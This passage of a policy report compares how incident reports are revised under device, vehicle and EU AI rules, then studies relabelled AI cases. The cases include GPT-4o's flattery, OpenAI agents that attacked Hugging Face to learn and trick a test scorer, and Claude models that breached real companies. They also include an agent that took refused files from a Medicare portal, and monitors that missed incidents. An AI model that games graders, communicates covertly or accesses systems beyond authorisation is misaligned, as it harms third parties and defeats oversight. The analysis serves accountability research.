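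Suppose the supplier of the hospital's software reported the missed bleed in March as a malfunction. If the supplier learned of the patient's disability on 20 June, it would have until 20 July to file a supplement. The first report is also due within 30 days, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 803.50*, but the supplement's deadline is counted from when the supplier learns the new information, however old the event is. A short supplement makes the change easy to see, but a reader needs both documents to know the current state of the case.

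The duty does not help when the first report already contains the right facts but is filed in the wrong category. In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues (2021) used software to search the written descriptions in the FDA's device database for words suggesting that a patient had died. The search found 290,141 reports. Reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths and the rest as injury, malfunction or "other", or with no category.

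The researchers then read a sample of 1,000 from the remaining 138,996 reports. In about 23 per cent, the patient had in fact died. Applied to all of them, the unrounded share gives the number of misfiled deaths:

0.227 × 138,996 ≈ 31,552

31,552 / (151,145 + 31,552) ≈ 0.17

About one in six reports of a patient's death was therefore filed in another category. The estimate assumes that the reports filed as deaths were classified correctly, and it misses deaths described in words that the software did not recognise. A description of a death also doesn't prove that the device caused it. The category still matters because the FDA reviews every report filed as a death, but not every report in the other categories.

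In most of these cases, the manufacturer would not need new information to correct the heading, because the description is enough. A duty that begins only when new information arrives can leave such errors in place for decades. The two deaths that Babic and colleagues found among 943 reports on AI devices may therefore be an undercount.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, requires American companies to report crashes if they make or operate vehicles with automated driving or certain driver assistance systems. The amended order took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies must report within five days for serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag, and monthly for some less serious crashes involving automated driving.

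A company must update a five-day report if it receives materially new or different information for any of nine fields, including the highest alleged severity, whether the automated system was engaged, the damage to the vehicle and the written account of the crash. The update is due by the 15th of the following month, so the company has between 15 and 45 days, depending on when it receives the information. Even an unverified allegation starts this period.

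Earlier versions of the order required a second report ten days after the company learned of a serious crash, which gave someone a reason to look at the case again on a particular date. The amended order saves companies from filing empty updates, but it relies more on new information reaching the right person.

Companies have no such duty to update monthly reports. But if a passenger from a minor crash later goes to hospital for treatment, the crash meets the conditions for a five-day report, and the company would presumably have to file one.

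The record of changes is more complete than in the medical system. A company cannot edit a report after submitting it. To update one, it submits an edited copy as a new version. The new version must contain all the required information and cannot refer the reader to an earlier report. The online system shows which report the new one came from and keeps a list of past activity. If a report contains an error, the company should tell NHTSA and may ask to replace the report.

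The list of nine fields leaves out the version of the automation feature, an important gap for vehicles whose software changes often. The form has a space for the version, but new information about it does not trigger an update. A company that reported the wrong version should correct the error, but this instruction is weaker than the monthly deadline. Companies can also ask the agency to keep the version confidential. When it agrees, outsiders cannot compare crashes before and after a software update.

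NHTSA warns on its data page that several companies may report the same crash with different values, so some charts add up to more than the number of crashes. The agency keeps files from earlier versions of the order in a separate archive, and combining them with the current files means comparing periods with different reporting rules.

### Staged reports under the EU's AI rules

The EU AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models both allow a company to report before it has finished investigating, but they set different deadlines. Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider that files an incomplete first report must complete it later, but the article sets no date for the complete report and does not require intermediate reports.

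Developers who sign the code of practice agree to update their report on an unresolved serious incident at least every four weeks and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code also sets deadlines for the first report, which Article 55 of the Act does not specify. These range from two to 15 days, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Stage | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of practice |
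|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
| First report | 2 to 15 days | 2 to 15 days |
| Intermediate report | None | At least every four weeks while unresolved |
| Complete or final report | No deadline | 60 days after resolution |

The code's schedule makes it harder for a company to leave an early guess uncorrected, since somebody has to return to the case every four weeks. Its weakness is the word "resolved", because a developer might consider an incident resolved once it has fixed the model, while the people affected are still ill. The code does not appear to provide for another report if an injury comes to light after the final one, so a disability like the one doctors found in June could easily fall outside the schedule.

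Article 73 will bind every provider of a high-risk system once the postponed rules apply. The code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must still meet the Act's reporting duty.

### What AI registers could borrow

The American crash reporting system has the most useful method for keeping old labels. Each version of a report is complete, nobody can edit it after submission, and readers can trace one version to the next. An AI register could add the short list of changes that the FDA requires, so readers would not have to compare two long forms line by line. It could also keep retracted notices public, with the reason beside them, as the nuclear regulator does. It should require an update whenever an operator corrects the recorded version of the AI system, even if the severity and description stay the same.

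Aviation's approach to evidence is harder to copy. Annex 13 requires the country where an accident happened to protect the evidence and keep the aircraft in safe custody for as long as the investigation needs it. If a new test for metal fatigue becomes available, investigators may be able to use it on the old parts. For an AI system, the equivalent of the wreckage is a working copy of the release, along with its settings and the inputs it received. The EU code asks signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but investigators can't test a model using only documents that describe it.

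Deadlines would carry over fairly easily. Manufacturers have 30 days to file a device supplement, which gives them time to check new information, and companies update crash reports monthly, so they can collect several changes in one update. Neither deadline would reveal a harm that nobody has noticed, so a register could also set a fixed date for a second review, perhaps 90 days after an event. In the March case, the hospital would then have contacted the patient in June, whether or not the patient had complained.

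### No review of old events when the product changes

Annex 13 requires a country to reopen an investigation when significant evidence appears, not when an airline modifies its aircraft. Revision under the American device rule depends on information that was missing from the first report, and revision under the crash order depends on new information in the listed fields. A software update released after the event meets neither condition. The descriptions of INES and the EU's staged reports also concern what investigators learn about the event.

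The closest thing to a review prompted by change is a review of safety recommendations. A federal law published by GovInfo requires the head of the NTSB to review the board's open recommendations at least every five years and determine whether each should be updated, closed or reissued in light of changed circumstances, new technologies and other developments. The board could then withdraw advice that a new cockpit warning has made unnecessary, but this would not change the classification of the accident that led to the advice.

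The EU code also requires developers to act when a model changes, but this duty concerns present risk. If a model's abilities, tools or uses change enough to undermine the case for its safety, the developer must update its report on the model. Past incidents and near misses can be reasons for such an update, but the code does not require the developer to relabel them.

It makes sense not to require suppliers to review the labels on all old events after every update. A supplier with four releases a year would spend much of its time reviewing cases without any new information about them. Annual totals would also keep changing with the product, even though the patients' outcomes had stayed the same.

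The argument for looking back is stronger for investigations. The procedures require action once evidence of an old fault appears, and an update may make that evidence easy to find. A supplier could run stored scans from past events with unknown causes through both the old release and the new one. If the new release recognises a bleed that the old one missed, engineers would have a clue to what went wrong. At the hospital, the supplier would compare results for four of the ten missed bleeds, since the scanner fault already explains the other six. The comparison alone would not change any labels, but if it led engineers to the old fault, the supplier would have new information about the original events, and the existing duties to update a report could then apply.

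## Cases in which an earlier outcome was relabelled

Since 2023, AI companies and regulators have relabelled several past events. Sometimes they learned more about the harm or who had caused it. In other cases they decided that an old warning had deserved more attention, or found an event that nobody had noticed. Two of the cases below involve released systems, a driverless taxi and a chatbot. The rest come from tests in 2026.

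### New claims about the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise first said publicly that the other driver had started the collision and that the taxi had braked hard. The company reported the crash to NHTSA the next day without mentioning the dragging, and left it out again in the fuller report due ten days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it heard about the dragging from another agency. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change what they did after a collision.

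The event was a crash with a serious injury from the start, so its basic label stayed the same. The dragging added a second cause, an error by the taxi's own software. Cruise's other taxis used the same software and kept driving for about three weeks with a fault the public did not know about.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to disclose it by showing the video, but connection problems interrupted playback. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false one. A duty to update reports when new information arrives would have helped little here, because Cruise already had the information when it filed the first report.

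The later label for OpenAI's GPT-4o rests on allegations. OpenAI released an excessively flattering update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It first described the problem as one of personality, but by 2 May it had recognised the flattery as a hazard, writing that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed the model to foster dependence. Seven more lawsuits, four of them over suicides, followed in November and also blamed the model's tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It told the court that his suicidal thoughts predated his use of ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use, and that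 ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the April update came out, so the withdrawn version cannot have contributed to his death. One of the men in the November lawsuits died in July, nearly three months after the withdrawal. The lawsuits concern GPT-4o as people used it over many months, and a register that listed these deaths under the April update would link them to the wrong version. Each death needs its own entry, with the release the person was using and the cause marked as alleged. If the families are right about the cause, a dangerous trait stayed in use for months, but if OpenAI is right, an earlier safety label would not have saved these people.

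### An unknown attacker identified

The remaining cases happened during training or testing at AI companies, and none involved a released product in ordinary use. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face. When the companies tested publicly available models, they had turned off some of the usual safeguards.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. The incident was therefore first labelled as a crime committed by an unknown attacker.

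Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own systems. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

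Whether this finding changes the event's label depends on the definition. The OECD's monitor classifies the event as an AI incident. Its AI-written reason, given in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is that a malfunction during testing led to the disruption of critical infrastructure. But the attack could already have qualified on 16 July, since an AI agent had done the damage, whoever had sent it. The American label "control incident" excludes actions that an adversary directed, so it would not have fitted on 16 July, when somebody appeared to have used an AI agent to attack Hugging Face. The label fitted after 20 July, but its definition dates only from October, so it belongs in the record as a second label.

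OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face about a week after its peak of 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the meantime, OpenAI's agents entered the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. According to MyJoyOnline, OpenAI added on 29 July, after its first admission, that its models had also used four accounts on four other services, which it considered less severe than the attack on Hugging Face.

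The account of the cause has also changed. Early reports said that the agents had broken in to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, research organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, concluded that the agents could already produce the answers. They told Forlini that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as their report, still calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. This disagreement does not change the label, but it affects the search for similar cases. An engineer who looked only for agents hunting for answers could miss agents that already had them and were trying to make those answers look legitimate.

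### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

The activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. According to OpenAI, the wider implications were "not yet understood" at that point, and the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board. OpenAI wrote in its 26 August technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It now calls the whole incident a "warning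 shot".

The caution about hindsight is fair. To judge the on-call staff's decision, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they received and how many of those were false alarms. An alert is a stronger reason to stop a test if it is the only one that month than if it is one of fifty.

Even without the July attack, there are still grounds for a new label. By 27 June, agents had already reached the internet without permission, and a team inside OpenAI had seen them do it. That may itself have been a control incident under the American definition, and it was at least a near miss. Others at OpenAI already knew some of what the people in charge did not know in early July.

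It is less certain that stopping the test in June would have protected Hugging Face. The outage and repairs in early July interrupted the tests, but the agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to ask why the agents were communicating. The label "security incident" probably mattered because it focused staff on the damaged service and stolen credentials rather than on that question. Once they had dealt with those problems, they had little reason to keep the tests closed.

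### Anthropic's search of past runs

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 past runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Until then, they had been recorded as ordinary test runs.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* reports that Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, had identified the three incidents in its first search by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. In one incident, a model had entered a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, malicious code that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

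In August, while preparing records for METR to examine, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

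The two searches give very different rates:

3 / 141,006 ≈ 1 incident in 47,000 runs

4 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1 incident in 120 million transcripts

Most of the transcripts added for the second figure gave Claude little or no opportunity to attack an outside system, so they provide little evidence of what it does when it has the opportunity. The second figure therefore does not mean that Claude was thousands of times safer than the first search suggested. The smaller set is closer to a measure of exposure, although it is incomplete because it leaves out the missed runs.

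The wider search found all four known incidents, which was a useful check. But Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, so the result can't establish how many unknown incidents the search would catch. There is also some reason to doubt a model's reading of another model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the incidents, they would have missed the one involving its Mythos 5 model, because that model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. The wider search did recognise that incident, but both could miss a subtler case of the same kind.

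For more than six months, nobody noticed the January incident or realised that the organisation needed to check its systems. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, and in each one a configuration error had left internet access open. If somebody had noticed the first incident in January, Anthropic and its partner might have found the error before they tested the later models.

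Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it described the three incidents as "closer to operational failures", because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. In its September assessment, it attributed them to two forms of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify its actions. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

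The new label came from experiments in which researchers restarted each model from points in its original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When Mythos 5 saw clearer signs that its targets were real, it acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Anthropic concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said they were.

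The old explanation is still partly right. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, attributes the internet access to a configuration error, and the September assessment agrees. The record should keep both the configuration error, which explains how the models came to reach real systems, and misalignment, which explains what they did there. Misalignment is the less settled cause because Anthropic is judging its own models, describes part of its evidence as weak, and has not studied the January incident in the same depth. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

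The same assessment also compares Mythos 5 with newer models in a simulated exercise based on the incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These figures are relevant to the present risk but do not affect how Mythos 5's actions in the incidents are labelled.

### The Australian government portal

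After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its records and found an earlier event. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased model was researching public spending on medicines during an internal test. When a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, refused it some information, the model obtained non-public files anyway.

OpenAI found the event on 11 August and reported it to the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, by an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The agency passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The delay therefore had two parts:

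18 June to 11 August: 54 days before OpenAI found the event

11 August to 10 September: 30 days before it told the government

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second part to "validating and investigating the facts". But at a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

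In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, calls the situation "obviously unacceptable". The two judgements are compatible because Marles was describing the harm and Albanese the conduct. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had read patients' records. The event might be only a hazard under the OECD definition. It fits the American definition of a control incident better, because the agent had continued after the portal refused it.

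Marles also said that the agents' activity on three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information. One of the sites belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The state's premier has since said that an OpenAI agent accessed a research database there, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had notified the state within 48 hours of another improper access because of new real-time monitoring. If that was a later event, it should get its own entry, and the June activity can keep its label.

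The delay caused little known harm. For 84 days, the government did not know that it had to secure an old portal or check whether the agent had reached anything else. If the files had contained patients' records, the patients would not have known during that time either.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. UA.News reports that the government will consider mandatory reporting, but The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia will require it and plans to introduce legislation next year. According to Infobae, the government's statement did not set deadlines or penalties, or define when a model is out of control.

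If a law had required notice within 48 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard by 13 August, 56 days after the event instead of 84. The first 54 days of delay would have remained, because OpenAI had not yet searched its records. A deadline shortens that part only if developers are also required to search.

### What prompted the new labels

| Case | First label | Later label | What prompted the change |
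|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | Collision started by another driver | Collision, then dragging by the taxi | Another agency told the state regulator |
| GPT-4o | Fault of behaviour | Alleged cause of deaths | Families' lawsuits |
| Hugging Face attack | Crime by an unknown attacker | Uninstructed action by OpenAI's agents | An alert and investigation at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 27 June alert | No reason to stop the test | Missed warning | Investigation after the attack |
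| Anthropic's first three incidents | Ordinary test runs | Operational failures, then misalignment | Search of past runs, then experiments |
| Anthropic's January incident | Ordinary test run | Incident | Preparation of records for METR |
| Australian portal | Ordinary test run | Unauthorised access | OpenAI's review of past activity |

None of these new labels resulted from a later change in the system. GPT-4o is the closest case, because OpenAI withdrew the update that had changed the model's behaviour. But the new label described the updated version itself, and the lawsuits concern people's experiences with GPT-4o over a longer period.

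Better searching explains the Anthropic and Australian cases, but the companies began these searches only after the attack on Hugging Face. Five of the seven rows in the table therefore stem from a single event or its aftermath, so they are weak evidence of how often companies find such cases without outside pressure. Anthropic's findings also had an effect at OpenAI. Two days after Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, of the three incidents, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one involving OpenAI's models. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that OpenAI spoke publicly about the German wiki its agents had filled with messages only after a Reuters story. The company said then that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

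The cases are also subject to selection bias. A company that relabels an event as more serious makes news, but one that finds an old incident was harmless has little reason to announce it, and few journalists would report it. It is therefore unsurprising that every label in the table moved towards greater seriousness or responsibility. Corrections in the other direction may also be common in AI, since nuclear plant operators retract notices often enough to need a procedure for it.

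Missing records narrow the group further. OpenAI and Anthropic could search because they had kept detailed transcripts of what their agents did. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025. The lack of cases in which an update exposed an old fault may have a similar cause, since few organisations may have kept their old versions and retested them.

Searches that cluster in time also distort trends when incidents are charted by date of discovery. Anthropic's January incident and the Australian access in June were both discovered in August, so they would add to a surge after the Hugging Face attack, followed by an apparent improvement once the searches ended. A chart by date of event would place them in January and June.
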